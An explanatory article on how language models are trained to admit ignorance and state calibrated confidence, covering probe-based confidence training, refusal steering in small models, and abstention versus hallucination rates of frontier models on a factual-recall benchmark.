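Post-training can directly teach a model to say it does not know, by finding questions that it gets wrong and training it to decline them. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, notes that Meta did this for Llama 3 with questions that the model answered confidently but incorrectly. Such training is limited by the quality of the signal it uses, and Cheang and colleagues' version mostly failed on errors that draw on real associations.

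Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Xi and colleagues describe a method called RLCR, which adds a Brier score to the usual reward for correct answers. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence leads to an average penalty of

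$$0.2 \times (0.9 - 1)^2 + 0.8 \times (0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.65.$$

Stating 20% confidence lowers the penalty to 0.16, the smallest possible for that answer. The model can still guess, but the user can see that it is guessing.

Xi and colleagues took the confidence from the model's hidden states instead. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of factual questions. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

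$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. On the hardest set, Qwen3-14B was right 6.6% of the time, and the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.66. A probe that read the hidden state between the model's reasoning and its answer had an ECE of 0.075.

The researchers then taught the model to state what the probe had read:

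1. They had the model answer trivia questions 20 times each, reasoning first and stating its confidence from 1 to 100.
2. They scored each answer with the probe.
3. They replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score and dropped examples in which the wording no longer fitted the number.
4. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining examples.

In one example, the model named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a stated confidence of 85%. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 66%, so the researchers changed the stated confidence to 66% and left the wrong answer unchanged.

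The table shows the ECE of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on new trivia questions and on the three other sets.

| Source of the stated confidence | Trivia | Other three sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Original model, rescaled to fit trivia results | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Trained on how often the model got each question right | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Trained on the probe's score for each answer | 0.024 | 0.113 |
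| Trained on the probe's average score for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

Accuracy on the other three sets rose only from 26% to 28%, so almost all of the improvement came from changes in the stated confidence. Fine-tuning on the same kind of examples without replacing the confidence left the ECE at 0.522.

The probe's scores made better training labels than the model's record on each question, which is surprising because the record more accurately predicted how often the model would be right. Xi and colleagues think the model can learn to state what its hidden states already contain. Where its record differs from what those states show, they think it can only memorise the labels one question at a time, which doesn't help with new questions. If they are right, the model had usable information before training but hadn't learned to state it.

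The trained model also inherits the limits of the probe, which mainly identified which questions the model could answer. The probe's AUROC was only about 0.65 when it had to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the model chose the same wrong answer to some questions however the researchers ordered the options. Every confidence measure they tried, including the probe, still gave these answers an average confidence of 65–89%. The training therefore passed on a signal of recall that misses errors the model makes consistently.

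### Refusals that turn into answers

A model may also begin to decline and then answer anyway. Kazei tested three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some questions were about well-known facts, some about obscure facts from before the models' training data ended, and the rest about later events.

Qwen3-1.7B answered 30% of the questions correctly, declined 19% and got 51% wrong. All 147 refusals were on questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions name a year. The model declined none of the obscure questions about older events, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Its refusals therefore seem to depend more on a recent date in the question than on a failure to recall the answer.

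The hidden state before the first word of the response contained information about whether the model would decline to answer. A probe of this state predicted refusals more accurately than the best method based on the question alone, by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B. The 2.2-point advantage in Llama 3.2 3B was too small to distinguish from chance variation.

Kazei then took 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had got wrong and pushed the model's hidden state towards refusal just before it wrote its first word. When the push was nearly as large as the hidden state itself, 97% of the replies opened with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% of the replies declined and the rest gave an answer. Making the model start with the same words, without changing its hidden state, also led to a refusal about a third of the time.

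Pushing the opposite way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of right answers stayed right. So the direction controls how a reply begins, but doesn't add or remove knowledge. A reply that opens with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023" can go on to admit ignorance or to claim that someone held some office that year. The samples were small, and Qwen3-1.7B graded its own replies, although a second model that searched the web agreed with most of its grades in the main test.

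The three models had nearly the same overall accuracy, 30–32%, but declined to answer at very different rates. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it didn't answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B declined only about a third. Kazei found a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that produces the opening of a refusal, but no feature that marks an invented answer. Qwen3-1.7B therefore appears to answer by default, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default unless it recognises a name.

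Llama's hidden states also contained more information about whether its answers would be right. On questions about entities of varying popularity, a probe beat the best prediction from the question by 24.9 percentage points for Llama, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B. Kazei suspects that post-training explains the difference, since reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no refusal training like Llama's. If so, such training may strengthen the internal signal as well as connect it to the answer. But the model families also differ in their pretraining data and design, so a proper test would compare copies of one model with and without the refusal training.

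### Knowledge and abstention in frontier models

A model can give fewer wrong answers because it knows more or because it declines more often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, makes it possible to separate the two. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it corresponds to the 50% threshold in the earlier table. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. If $a$ is the accuracy and $h$ the hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly is

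$$w = h\,(1 - a).$$

More knowledge raises $a$, while more abstention on questions the model can't answer lowers $h$.

In the latest results, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, so even the model with the most knowledge gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

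Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of any model. This rate covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly, so it got at most about 4% of all the questions wrong, a third of Fable's share. But its net score was no higher than 64, the score of the third-placed entry, so its accuracy can't have been much above 65%. It must have declined or only partly answered about a third of the questions or more.

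In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43. The table compares the three models, with shares calculated from the rounded scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (older questions) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | at most 66% | at most 4% | at least 32% | 4% |

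From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, wrong answers fell by 12 percentage points. If the hallucination rate had stayed at 73%, the rise in accuracy alone would have reduced wrong answers from 24% to about 15%. Greater knowledge accounts for 7 to 9 of the 12 points, depending on whether the change in hallucination rate or in accuracy is counted first. This estimate is rough because the two models answered different sets of questions. The newer set leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the real gain in knowledge was probably larger.

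A low hallucination rate is weak evidence of how much a model knows. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the older questions, at 1%, presumably because it declined almost everything it couldn't answer. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding hallucinations.

These scores also don't show whether a model declines the questions it would have got wrong. If Gemini 4 Carbon had answered the questions it declined, it might have got nearly all of them wrong or many of them right. Making it answer every question would settle this. If it were much less accurate on the questions it had declined than on the rest, that would show it tends to decline when it can't recall the answer.

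A comparison of two Anthropic models provides a little evidence of this kind. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it can't look anything up. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. If that score is also right answers minus wrong ones, the extra wrong answers slightly outnumbered the extra right ones. That would mean the model had started to answer questions on which it had slightly less than an even chance of being right, which is about where guessing stops raising the score.
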